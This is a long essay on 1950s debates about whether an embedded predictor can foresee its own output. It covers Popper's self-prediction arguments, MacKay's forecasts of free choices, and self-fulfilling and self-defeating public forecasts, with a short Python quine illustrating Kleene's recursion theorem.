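# Mid-century arguments that a predictor cannot fully predict its own output

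## Determinism, predictability and forecasts that become known

Most predictions do not affect what they predict. Calculating the date of an eclipse, for example, does nothing to the moon. But a predictor, whether a person or a machine, is part of the world and can affect some of what it predicts, such as its own next state, the choice of someone who hears the prediction, or the actions of a public that reads it in the newspaper. Between 1950 and 1960, three debates about these cases reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future states. Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, argued that a forecast of a free choice does not bind the person who makes the choice. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and the social scientist Herbert Simon in a separate paper, proved that a published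 forecast can still come true.

### Laplace's intelligence

All three debates start, openly or not, from an idea in the *Essay on probabilities* (1814) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He described an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and that can carry out any calculation on those data. It could cover the motions of the planets and the lightest atom in one formula, and would know both the past and the future with certainty. Laplace applied this to people too, holding that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it.

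Laplace drew his evidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and the comet returned. Laplace thought that the same regularity governs everything, down to the path of a single molecule of air, and that only our ignorance makes the molecule seem different from the comet. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined.

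Determinism and predictability are different claims. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Predictability is the thesis that someone or something could work out those later states in advance. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers write determinism as an equation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), U<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>L</sub>(U<sub>0</sub>), where a law-like function f<sub>L</sub> takes the state of the universe at the start, U<sub>0</sub>, to exactly one state at any later time t. The equation includes no predictor, so it could hold in a universe with nobody in it to calculate anything.

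Chaotic systems show how wide the gap between determinism and predictability can be. In such a system, a tiny difference at the start can grow indefinitely large. The biologist John Maynard Smith gives the example of turbulence, which looks random although a fully deterministic model accounts for it, in a London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, Popper's later book on the subject. If an error in measuring the starting state doubles every hour, it is about a billion times as large after thirty hours, and each further hour of forecast requires a starting measurement twice as exact.

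A defender of Laplace can dismiss this objection because the imagined intelligence has exact data. It is harder to say whether anything remains unpredictable to a predictor with unlimited data and computing power. The answer depends on whether the predictor is part of the system it is predicting.

### Predictors outside and inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor stands outside the universe, knows its initial state and laws perfectly, and predicts without affecting it. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe it predicts, such as a very clever person or a very powerful computer. Laplace gave his intelligence no location, but its calculations never disturb the world, so it is in effect external. For an external predictor, determinism implies predictability almost immediately, because the predictor can apply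 f<sub>L</sub> to U<sub>0</sub>.

An embedded predictor is finite, its instruments are imprecise, and it may have to store a quantity whose decimal expansion never ends. Rummens and Cuypers set these limits aside by allowing their embedded predictor unlimited memory, perfect measurements and the ability to complete any calculation in a finite time. They still deny that determinism makes everything predictable for it, because its predictions, unlike those of an external predictor, are themselves physical events in the same causal chain as the events they are about.

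Some writers in this literature build predictability into the word "determinism", which causes confusion. Izolda Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, treats "scientific determinism" as equivalent to predictability in principle, so a proof that some embedded predictor must fail is enough to refute it. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, concluded from a similar proof only that determinism does not imply total predictability. He thought exact laws might still explain an action afterwards, even though nobody could have inferred it beforehand. Scriven's usage is better, because if determinism is a claim about what fixes what, a limit on predictors inside the world does not count against it.

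### Three tasks for an embedded predictor

An embedded predictor may have to predict itself, a person who hears the prediction, or a crowd that reads it. Much of the apparent conflict between the debates comes from confusing these cases.

In self-prediction, the predictor has to describe its own later states or outputs, including those it will pass through while it is still calculating. It may be unable to finish the prediction, even if nobody else ever learns of it.

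Predicting someone who may hear the prediction is different, because a sound prediction may become false once that person learns of it. In a mild example from Scriven, an insurance agent reads a driver's terrible record and refuses to sell the driver collision cover. The agent has announced nothing, but the driver can see what the agent expects, takes more care, and has no accident. Scriven therefore holds that such a prediction fails because the person concerned understands it and has both the motive and the means to act on it, whether or not it is published.

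A forecast about a crowd usually concerns a total, which can stay the same even when individuals change what they do. If a forecaster expects 50,000 people to cross a bridge tomorrow, and two of them change their minds in opposite directions, the forecast is just as accurate. A total can also change by a small amount, whereas a single person's choice between two doors can only switch from one to the other.

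Takács objects to keeping the first two tasks apart. Once a prediction affects the person it is about, predictor and predicted are no longer independent, and on this view the predictor then faces the problem of self-prediction. This is partly right, because a forecaster who means to announce a prediction has to allow for the announcement, which is one of the forecaster's own future outputs. But the announcement is only a word or a number, not the forecaster's entire later state. Sealing the prediction in an envelope removes the difficulty, at least if the person can't guess what is inside, but it doesn't help a machine whose task is to predict itself.

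### Private and public predictions

The envelope marks a distinction that Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made central. A private prediction stays hidden from the people it concerns. A public one reaches them. As the computer scientists Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, summarise the point, private predictions have no causal power, while public predictions can alter the course of events. (Scriven's insurance agent is a reminder that a forecaster can make a prediction public without saying a word.)

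The best-known account of how a public prediction can alter events is the story of a bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948). In the story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour hurry to take their money out, and the queue frightens others into joining it. Because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals ruin the bank by the end of the second day.

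Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false view of a situation leads people to behave in a way that makes the view true. It bothered him that whoever spread the rumour could then point to the closed doors as proof. He applied the idea mainly to race in America. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little choice but to break strikes. Merton observed that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries that admitted Black workers.

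Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, has since tightened the definition. Because there is sometimes no prior fact for a belief to be false about, Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Had the depositors trusted the bank, for example, it would have survived. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a response to the facts it created. This excludes British drivers, who keep left because each expects the others to, but who understand why they do it. Only the causal condition matters to whether a public forecast can come true, since a forecast is no less accurate when everyone understands how it came true.

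In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, in which a prediction changes behaviour so that the predicted event fails to happen. He called this the "suicidal prophecy", though the usual term now is "self-defeating". The standard example is traffic, where drivers who are told that a road is clear fill it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference between traffic jams and bank runs to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who choose the road they think will be empty. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a panic.

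Merton believed that predictions influence what they predict only in human affairs. He used Laplace's own example, Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by predictions of its return. Scriven replied that predicting a comet's return on a certain date might provoke a successful effort to intercept and destroy it. The division between nature and society is therefore only a rough guide to which forecasts can make themselves false. This can happen wherever a forecast reaches a person or machine able to act on the predicted event.

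### The response function

A worked example makes the relation between forecast and outcome exact. The numbers are invented. Suppose that on an ordinary morning 70 per cent of the commuters into a town take the bridge and the rest take the tunnel. A forecaster who knows this and keeps quiet is right. Now let the local radio station broadcast a forecast P, the percentage who will take the bridge. Drivers dislike queues, so the higher the forecast, the more of them switch to the tunnel. Say that the percentage who actually take the bridge is then

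R(P) = 80 − 0.6P.

The rule R is the response function, which gives the outcome R(P) that follows if the forecaster publishes the forecast P. Broadcasting 70, the correct private forecast, sends so many drivers to the tunnel that only 38 per cent cross the bridge. If the station broadcasts 38 the next day, about 57 per cent cross. Setting the outcome equal to the forecast gives P = 80 − 0.6P, hence 1.6P = 80 and P = 50, the only forecast that remains correct when broadcast.

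A forecast P is self-consistent if R(P) = P, or in mathematical terms, if P is a fixed point of R. In the example, the forecast of 50 is true only if it is made public, and the forecast of 70 is true only if it is kept private.

A forecast can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling. If no one interferes with the comet, its response function is flat, meaning that it returns on the same day whatever date astronomers publish. The only self-consistent forecast is therefore the one that would have been correct if kept private. For Merton's bank, if the depositors believe whatever they hear, both collapse and survival are self-consistent forecasts, and publishing either one brings it about. For the bridge, most forecasts are self-defeating, but one is still self-consistent. A match between forecast and outcome therefore does not show whether the forecast influenced the outcome.

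### Chronology, 1928 to 1965

| Year | Forecasts about society | Predictions about machines and persons |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | The economist Oskar Morgenstern argues that economic forecasts, once published with authority, invalidate themselves | |
| 1936 | Merton discusses prophecies that destroy themselves | |
| 1948 | Merton coins "self-fulfilling prophecy" | Popper reads an early version of his paper on indeterminism |
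| 1950 | | Popper publishes the paper, on quantum and classical physics |
| 1954 | Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon, publish their proofs | |
| 1957 | | MacKay publishes "Brain and will" |
| 1960 | | MacKay's argument appears in the philosophy journal *Mind* |
| 1965 | Scriven replies to Simon | Scriven compares his own result with Popper's and MacKay's |

Historians disagree about whom the 1954 papers were answering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present them as a formal counterpoint to Morgenstern, while Palacio-Vera sees them in retrospect as a response to the literature that Merton started. On either reading, the papers challenge much the same belief, that social scientists cannot make public predictions that turn out to be correct.

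Popper's 1950 paper argued against Laplace. MacKay credits it with the basic logical point in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, a popular article for Christian graduates, and extends that point from calculating machines to people. According to *MacKay bib*, a list of his writings, MacKay presented the argument at a philosophy congress in Venice in 1958, two years before the *Mind* version, and was answering a critic named Williams by 1961. Popper used his own result against theories of history. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which extends the claim to every scientific predictor, human or mechanical.

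Popper also knew of the social problem. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled an oracle by trying to escape it. But the social-science and philosophical discussions stayed largely separate until Scriven. He began from the sociologists' self-defeating predictions, answered an objection based on Simon's theorem, and sorted the philosophers' results into limits on computers, on belief and on inference. The discussions soon separated again. Rummens and Cuypers describe the argument of the later 1960s and 1970s as mainly a British philosophical dispute about determinism and free will. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace machine-learning research on predictions that change their own targets back through the 1954 papers to Morgenstern.

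## Popper: a calculating machine cannot fully foresee its own future states

Popper set out his argument in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, which the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science published in two parts in 1950. He also presented it at Princeton that year, with Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience. He thought logic alone could show that classical physics, like quantum physics, does not support determinism. Quantum physicists had often said that classical physics implies determinism. According to *Popper on Determinism* (Clark, 1995), he regarded his criticism of determinism as crucial to his defence of human freedom, creativity and rationality.

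### Prediction from within

Laplace's intelligence may need infinitely many data, each infinitely exact, so nobody can test a claim about it. Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, explains that Popper therefore replaced it with a machine. This "predictor" is a physical object that obeys the laws of classical physics. It measures what lies within a finite region around it and makes predictions.

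The predictor's tasks are finite too. Each task specifies a future moment, a finite degree of precision, and some events to predict, such as the velocities of certain particles, in a bounded mechanical system that is well enough shielded from outside influence. "Scientific" determinism is the thesis that for every such task, someone could in principle build a predictor that carries it out. *The Open Universe*, the book in which Popper developed the argument, adds a condition that he called accountability. It must be possible to work out beforehand how precise the starting measurements have to be, so that a forecaster can't blame a failed prediction on rough measurements.

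Popper was asking whether the world is predictable from within, so a single task that no predictor could carry out would show that it is not. The task he proposed was for a machine to predict its own future in full, including everything it does while working out and recording the prediction.

Popper argued that a machine's inability to fully predict itself also limits how well it can predict other things. It could leave itself out of its predictions only if it were behind what he called a "one-way membrane", which would let information in but no influence out. No such membranes exist, and once the surroundings react to the machine, it can't predict them without also predicting itself.

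How much this matters depends on how strongly the predictor influences what it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can safely ignore the gravitational pull that their calculations exert on Jupiter. Popper's limit therefore doesn't affect most of astronomy, only predictions where the predictor's own effects are too large to neglect at the precision required.

### Describing the describer

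The 1950 paper contains three arguments that self-prediction must fail. The first is that a machine can't fully describe its own act of describing. Popper later illustrated this with a person drawing a plan of the room they are sitting in. The plan can show the table, the chair and even the sheet of paper, but it never shows the stroke being drawn now, because adding that stroke takes another one.

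The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* is in the same position. He has spent a year writing his life story and has covered only the first day, so every day of writing leaves him with more to write.

Whether a machine can finish describing its own events depends on how many new events each description creates. Suppose it has 1,000 events to describe, and describing each one creates k more that it must also describe. The second batch then contains 1,000k events, the third 1,000k², and so on. The backlog doubles each round if k is 2 and stays the same if k is 1. But if one entry can cover two events, k is ½, and the batches shrink to 500, 250, 125 and eventually a single entry, which can include a statement that it is the last.

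The argument therefore works only if a description is at least as long as what it describes. That is reasonable if a full description has to list every movement of every part, but not if the machine may summarise. A machine with a regular routine can summarise a great deal.

### The Gödelian question

Popper's second argument borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic has some arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In particular, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

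Suppose someone asks a predictor at time t whether, at a later time t′, it will be able to answer the question "Is the information you now have consistent?" The consistency question is undecidable for the predictor at t′. Popper concluded that the predictor also cannot settle, at t, the physical question of what it will be able to do at t′.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor need not take up the Gödelian question. Its designer can make it return an error message whenever anyone asks it a mathematical question. The error message is a physical event, and the machine can easily predict at t that it will print one, even if the mathematical question has no answer within the system.

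The argument also has a problem that appears even without redesigning the machine. If the machine searches for a proof of the Gödelian question until noon, a second machine of the same design could show what it will have printed by then by running the same program for the same number of steps. Gödel's theorem is about whether a proof exists anywhere among infinitely many candidates, whereas a forecast for noon concerns only the finite number that the machine can try by then, so the undecidability doesn't carry over to the forecast. The machine may still be too slow to finish the simulation before noon, but Gödel's theorem has nothing to do with speed.

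Only one of Popper's three arguments that self-prediction is impossible uses Gödel's theorem. Takács holds that Popper derived the impossibility from that theorem, so that Popper's case depends on whether the theorem applies. This reading makes Popper's position look weaker than it is.

### Keeping the information up to date

The third argument is that a machine can't have complete and current information about itself. Suppose it measures its own state, S, and stores the result. Storing the result changes its memory, so its state is now S₁. If it then records S₁, its state becomes S₂, and so on, so the record is always one step behind.

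Takács makes a similar argument about a person, Peter, whose computer predicts his decision from the state of his brain, S, and the laws of nature, L. When Peter reads the prediction, P, on the monitor, his brain changes, so S no longer describes it. The correct premises are now L and S′, which is S plus his knowledge of P, and they may yield a different prediction, P′. Takács concludes that Peter can never get ahead of the process.

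This doesn't quite follow. A record can allow for its own existence. For example, a clerk who files a warehouse's inventory inside the warehouse can include the line "one inventory". Similarly, P′ may be the same as P. If the monitor shows that Peter will have tea, and he doesn't mind, he can read the prediction and still have tea. The argument works only if Peter contradicts every prediction he reads, and Takács says only that he is able to.

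The demand for *complete* information has more force. If a memory has n cells, a full list of their contents takes up all n, leaving no room for the program that would use it. A shorter description may fit, but only if the contents have some pattern.

Rummens and Cuypers set aside the first and third arguments because they concern limited information, and they allow their own predictor unlimited memory. They are right that this removes the difficulty. If the cells of an endless memory are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, cell 2 can repeat cell 1, cell 4 can repeat cell 2, and in general cell 2n can repeat cell n. The even-numbered cells then hold a complete copy of the whole memory, including the copy, and the odd-numbered cells are free for other work.

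Popper could answer that his predictor is a physical machine, and that no physical machine has endless memory. This is fair, since "scientific" determinism is a thesis about machines that someone could build. But Popper wanted a limit that follows from logic, and running out of memory seems more like an engineering limit. Rummens and Cuypers read a passage near the end of the 1950 paper as his own admission that the arguments are not fully convincing.

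### A program that contains its own description

A machine can contain a complete description of its own program. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, twelve years before Popper's paper, so it would be wrong to summarize Popper's argument as showing that no machine can contain a complete description of itself.

The trick works in ordinary English. Consider the instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

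Anyone who carries it out prints the instruction itself. The words in quotation marks do two jobs, once as text to print and once as text to quote, and this is how the description avoids having to be longer than itself. Here is the same trick as a complete program in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line prints the template with a quoted copy of itself inserted at the mark %r. The other marks produce a line break and a percent sign. The output is exactly these two lines.

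Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this from printing to any computation. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program and an input. Then there is a program e such that, for every input y,

e(y) = f(e, y).

In other words, e computes f on its own code and the input. To prove that such an e exists, let s(p, x) be the program obtained by building x into the program p as its first input. Let q be the program that takes x and y and computes f(s(x, x), y), and let e be s(q, q). Running e on y is then the same as running q on q and y, which gives f(s(q, q), y) = f(e, y).

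A program can therefore obtain its own complete code and count its instructions, or simulate itself from the first step. This raises the question of what remains of Popper's claim.

A full prediction in Popper's sense must describe the machine's state, which changes during the run even though the code does not. The code and the input determine every state, so the machine has all the information it needs, but it can't compute the states soon enough. If simulating one step takes ten real steps, then after 1,000 steps the simulation has only reached step 100, which the machine passed 900 steps earlier. Even at one real step per simulated step, the simulation would never get ahead of the machine.

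In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper wrote that a predictor trying to predict its own results reaches its answer only after the event, when it is too late for a prediction. I think this is the best version of his argument, and the recursion theorem doesn't refute it.

### Machines that predict themselves correctly

A machine can make a prediction without running a simulation. If someone asks it "What will you answer?" and it prints "yes", it has predicted its own output correctly. Any other answer would also have been correct. Rummens and Cuypers describe cases like this with the equation P = P, which every value of P solves.

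Other questions have right and wrong answers. For the question "How many letters will your answer have?", the answer "four" is true, while "three" (five letters) and "five" (four letters) are false. "Four" is a self-consistent forecast in the sense of the bridge example, and a machine can find it by checking the number words before it prints anything. Similarly, a machine that only adds one to a counter every second can work out with a single addition what the counter will show in a year.

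The claim that no machine can predict its own results is false if taken literally, but a stronger kind of self-prediction does fail. For example, a machine with 1,000 memory cells that prints one symbol per step cannot list the contents of every cell for each of its next million states before each state occurs. The lists would contain a billion symbols, and the machine can print only a million symbols in a million steps.

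Shorter descriptions would help, as they do for the counter. But no method of finding shortcuts works for every program, for reasons closely related to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. What remains of Popper's result is therefore that no general method gives a calculating machine all of its own later states ahead of time. A machine could still make any number of correct predictions about itself.

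### The growth of knowledge

Popper used the result to argue against "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the steps of the refutation he gave in his 1957 preface. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that theories that try to are misconceived.

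The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, since anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. Someone in 1957 who clearly understood how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge. For a strict proof, he relied on the impossibility of self-prediction, which he extended from single machines to "societies" of interacting predictors. Scientists who exchange results make up one large predictor, which can't predict its own future results however many members it has.

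A common objection is that people can sometimes roughly predict the future. Mises Wire gives the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. In a more detailed case from chemistry, Dmitri Mendeleev described several undiscovered elements in 1871, including their approximate atomic weights, and chemists found three of them within fifteen years.

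Popper could reply that Mendeleev's forecast was itself new knowledge, so what he foresaw was already partly known in 1871. But Baczyński explains that by the growth of knowledge Popper meant the acceptance of theories that people do not yet accept or do not yet know. People can sometimes forecast acceptance. For example, a scientist may have good reason to expect that next year's experiment will convince the doubters.

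The surviving claim about machines doesn't close this gap, because it rules out only a general method for foreseeing everything a society will come to know, while Popper needed the growth of knowledge to be unpredictable wherever it matters to history. It also doesn't rule out prediction from outside. A second society with faster computers could in principle foresee the discoveries of the first, as long as it didn't tell the first about them. Clark judges that in 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach effectively criticised Popper's arguments against historicism.

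Popper said that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He said that social scientists could still test their theories, including economic ones, by predicting what will happen under given conditions. He was not attacking predictions such as a forecast of next month's wheat price.

### From unpredictability to indeterminism

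Most commentators think that Popper's argument doesn't establish indeterminism, although he titled his paper "Indeterminism" and gave *The Open Universe* the subtitle *An Argument for Indeterminism*. Popper argues that a system can't be fully predicted from within. To conclude that determinism is false, he also needs the premise that determinism implies predictability from within. His own set-up gives a reason to doubt that premise, because his predictor is a classical machine, each of whose states fixes the next even though the machine fails to foresee them in time.

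The philosopher W. B. Gallie objected that, once an event has happened, a full enough description of the earlier state may still entail it, even if nobody could have done the calculation sooner. According to Baczyński, Popper accepted that his argument does not rule out this kind of determinism. He had meant to refute only the "scientific" version, and with it the belief that people can improve their predictions as much as they like. He also believed he had shown that the successes of science are no evidence for determinism.

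The philosopher Anthony O'Hear doubts that Popper's argument threatens even "scientific" determinism. He sees no reason for a determinist to promise a predictor for every task. The tasks that Popper proved impossible all involve a predictor's information about itself, so a determinist can exclude them from the definition and otherwise keep the same position. Baczyński shares some of this worry and adds that if Popper can always reply that he was attacking a different determinism, no criticism of his argument can succeed.

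Popper's definition has some merit, though. Without some restriction, determinism is trivially true, because the universe has only one history, and for any single history some mathematical function maps each moment to the state of the world at that moment, even if its events are all accidents. Takács uses this point to defend equating determinism with predictability, which at least makes determinism a claim that could turn out false.

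But there are other ways to make it substantial. Rummens and Cuypers require the function to be law-like, which excludes a mere list of whatever happened. Their account is incomplete because they don't say exactly what makes a function law-like. But that question belongs to the theory of laws, and adding a predictor doesn't answer it, because a predictor needs laws to calculate with.

In classical physics, one of D and W can also hold without the other even when no self-reference is involved. Clark cites 1983 work by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards on classical systems in which an equation can determine a later state that no algorithm can calculate from the earlier one.

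Popper's commentators differ on how much he was claiming. Takács reads him as holding that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. John Maynard Smith, in a review in the London Review of Books, reads him more modestly. On his reading, Popper concedes that nobody can refute the picture of the world as a film whose later frames already exist, and argues only that science doesn't establish it. The modest reading fits Popper's reply to Gallie better.

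Even the modest claim is open to dispute. Popper called classical physics "prima facie deterministic" and insisted that this described the theory, not necessarily the world. He compared theories to nets that people make to catch the world, and warned against mistaking features of the net for features of the catch. For example, the success of a mathematically simple theory doesn't prove that the world is simple. But determinism seems different from simplicity. If a theory implies that each state of the world has exactly one successor, and the theory is true, then the world is deterministic. Evidence for such a theory is evidence for determinism, whether or not any machine inside the world can work out the successor in time.

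## MacKay: a forecast of a free choice does not bind the person who makes it

Popper's machine fails because it can't finish predicting its own behavior in time. An observer who studies somebody else's brain, however, could in principle finish the calculation before the person acts. Donald MacKay asked what such a forecast would imply for that person. He gave his best-known answer in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960) and defended it until he died in 1987.

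### A fully mechanical brain

The idea came from a thought experiment. MacKay belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists, including Alan Turing, who met in London to discuss how the brain works. In about 1952 he asked the club to imagine a device, later called the "cerebroscope", that shows a person the state of their own brain as they watch. If the device reports what the viewer believes, and the viewer believes the report, the viewer then has a new belief that the report leaves out. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, compares the result to the howl of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

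MacKay used this against what he called the "stock argument" about free will. According to that argument, if physical causes fix everything that happens in my brain, and my decisions follow uniquely from what happens there, then a fully informed observer could know what I will choose before I choose it. My impression of choosing freely would therefore be an illusion, due only to my ignorance of the facts.

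Many defenders of free will reject the opening premise. The astronomer Arthur Eddington hoped that quantum physics would leave some of the brain's activity undetermined. But MacKay argued, in his article for Christian graduates, that random events in the brain would make people feel less in control of their decisions. He therefore granted the premise for the sake of argument, although he thought nobody knew whether it was true, and tried to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

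### When the chooser reads the forecast

Suppose Ann is about to order tea or coffee. An observer has a complete description of her brain and of everything that will affect it, and calculates that she will order tea. The observer tells nobody, and Ann orders tea. MacKay accepts all of this. The observer was correct to expect tea and would have been mistaken to expect anything else.

Now suppose the observer shows Ann the description before she orders. MacKay assumes that a person's beliefs can't change unless their brain physically changes. The observer described Ann's brain as it was before she believed the description, so if she comes to believe it, it is no longer accurate. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk to a Christian audience, MacKay called such a description "incredible" in a strict sense, because any attempt by Ann to believe it would make it out of date.

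Like Takács's Peter, Ann could read the forecast and still order tea, although MacKay sometimes writes as if an outdated description of a brain were the same as a false forecast of an action. In this example, though, reading the forecast changes her choice. She realizes that she always orders tea, so she orders coffee.

In the discussion after the talk, C. W. Hume asked whether the observer could lie. A physiologist might work out that a man who hears "porridge" will choose prunes out of cussedness, and so tell him "porridge" while keeping the accurate forecast of prunes secret. MacKay replied that this physiologist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he heard.

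### The adjusted description

A more honest observer can try to allow for the effect of the disclosure, and MacKay agreed in the talk that this sometimes works. If reading a description of her breathing would excite Ann and make her breathe faster, the observer can calculate this in advance and give her a description that her breathing will match once she has read it. But MacKay denied that this could work for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description would produce. In the article for Christian graduates, he relied on the same endless regress as in Peter's case.

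Neither reason is convincing. An adjusted description is about Ann's brain after she reads it, so her brain needn't be in that state beforehand. And the corrections can end, as they can for Peter. Suppose that if Ann reads "coffee", she orders coffee if she believes it and falls back on tea if she doesn't. The observer starts with "tea", finds that showing it to her would lead her to order coffee, and tries "coffee" instead. If she will believe that forecast, the observer can stop, because "coffee" is then self-consistent, like the forecast of 50 per cent for the bridge.

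MacKay had a better answer, set out in Coghill's *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (2023) and Christopher Tinker's *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy* (2004). He agreed that Ann would be correct to believe an adjusted description, but argued that she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, because it would then be false. According to MacKay, a forecast has an unconditional claim to a person's assent only if that person would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. A forecast that meets both conditions binds that person.

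| Forecast | Whose belief | True if that person believes it? | True if that person disbelieves it? | Binding on that person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea", kept secret | The observer's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tea", shown to Ann | Ann's | No | No | No |
| "Coffee", shown to Ann | Ann's | Yes | No | No |

MacKay concludes that the same forecast can be binding on a silent observer but not on the person whose choice it concerns. This can hold even if the forecast is true and the observer is right every time. It can also hold when self-consistent forecasts exist, and "coffee" is one, so the theorems of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, which show when such forecasts exist, don't refute MacKay. His argument also doesn't require Ann to do the opposite of whatever she reads, which would leave the observer with no adjusted forecast to offer.

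Tinker adds that the adjusted forecast isn't binding on the observer either, since its truth depends on whether Ann believes it. This goes too far. A second observer in another building might know that Ann is about to read "coffee" and have calculated that she will believe it. That observer would be right to expect coffee and wrong to expect tea, because the second observer's beliefs don't affect Ann. Whether a forecast binds someone depends on whether their own belief in it helps to cause the outcome.

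### A truth that one person cannot believe

MacKay drew a more ambitious conclusion, which he called logical relativity by analogy with Einstein's physics. He held that before Ann chooses, she and the observer would be right to believe different things, and that the observer's view is no more "the true state of affairs" than hers. In *Man as a Mechanism*, he reasoned that the truth is something anyone would be right to believe. Because Ann would be wrong to believe the observer's description, he concluded that it isn't true, only valid for the observer. She would be right to believe that she has a decision to make and that nobody will make it for her. Once she has ordered, she can read the observer's notes and agree that they were accurate.

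The philosopher C. J. F. Williams attacked this step within the year, in the journal *Analysis*. He pointed out that a statement of the form "Ann is mistaken in thinking that p" is also one that Ann can't believe. Suppose she thinks her umbrella is in her bag, and it isn't. Everyone else can believe that she is mistaken, but she can't, because if she accepted it she would no longer think the umbrella was there. But it is simply true that she is mistaken, not just true for other people.

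MacKay replied in *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill*, a two-page note, that a proposition can't be true for everybody if it is untrue for anybody. Norman draws on MacKay's later work for a further difference between the umbrella and tea cases. Ann can later admit that she was at fault about the umbrella, but nobody makes a mistake when the observer keeps quiet and she orders tea.

That difference seems to concern blame rather than truth. The secret forecast "tea" would be false if Ann believed it, but she doesn't believe it, and it is true. Williams also argued that the obstacle is causal, not logical. The observer's evidence includes Ann's ignorance of the forecast, so telling her makes that evidence out of date. An astrologer who could read her future in the stars would not have this problem, because telling her would not change the stars. I think Williams was right on both points. MacKay's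 claim about which forecasts are binding on whom still holds, but it doesn't require truth to vary from one person to another.

### The exchange of 1970 to 1973

Ten years later, the physicist P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans returned to the argument in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (1970). It appeared in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, which had also published Popper's paper. They argued that even in a deterministic universe, there are limits on what any subsystem can predict, and that these limits are not just gaps in its information.

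It is hard to infer freedom from this limit, because it applies to every subsystem, including a pocket calculator, and nobody thinks that it makes the calculator free. MacKay had written in the 1950s that unpredictability was not the proper solution to the problem of free will. When Hume asked him whether a computer program could reproduce the chooser's situation, he said that it could reproduce the logic, but that a computer handles only the symbols of beliefs, so the question of what is true for the computer doesn't arise. His case therefore depends on rational assent, meaning Ann's ability to ask what she ought to believe about her own choice, which he thought a machine lacked.

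In 1971 the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, an indeterminist like Popper, offered MacKay an "amendment" that would avoid relative truth. In a simple version, the observer would replace "Ann will order tea" with "If Ann doesn't hear of this forecast, she will order tea." Everyone can accept this, including Ann, because if she reads it, she learns only what she would have done had she not heard of it.

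MacKay answered his critics in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe* (1971). He objected that the amended forecast does not adequately represent the silent observer's unconditional expectation of tea. He wrote that however many conditions one adds to a forecast, its truth for the chooser remains open until the chooser makes up his mind. But Coghill notes an important concession by MacKay, who granted that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct prediction of the choice, and that a chooser who claimed the power to falsify the observers' secret expectations would be deluded.

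This is hard to reconcile with the article for Christian graduates, where MacKay wrote, of the same silent observer, that the chooser undoubtedly has the power to falsify the prediction and lacks only the opportunity. The two passages are consistent if he meant the power to falsify the prediction once the observer discloses it. Ann has that power, but the stock argument concerns an occasion on which nobody shows her the prediction. A supporter of that argument can agree that she would have acted differently on a different occasion.

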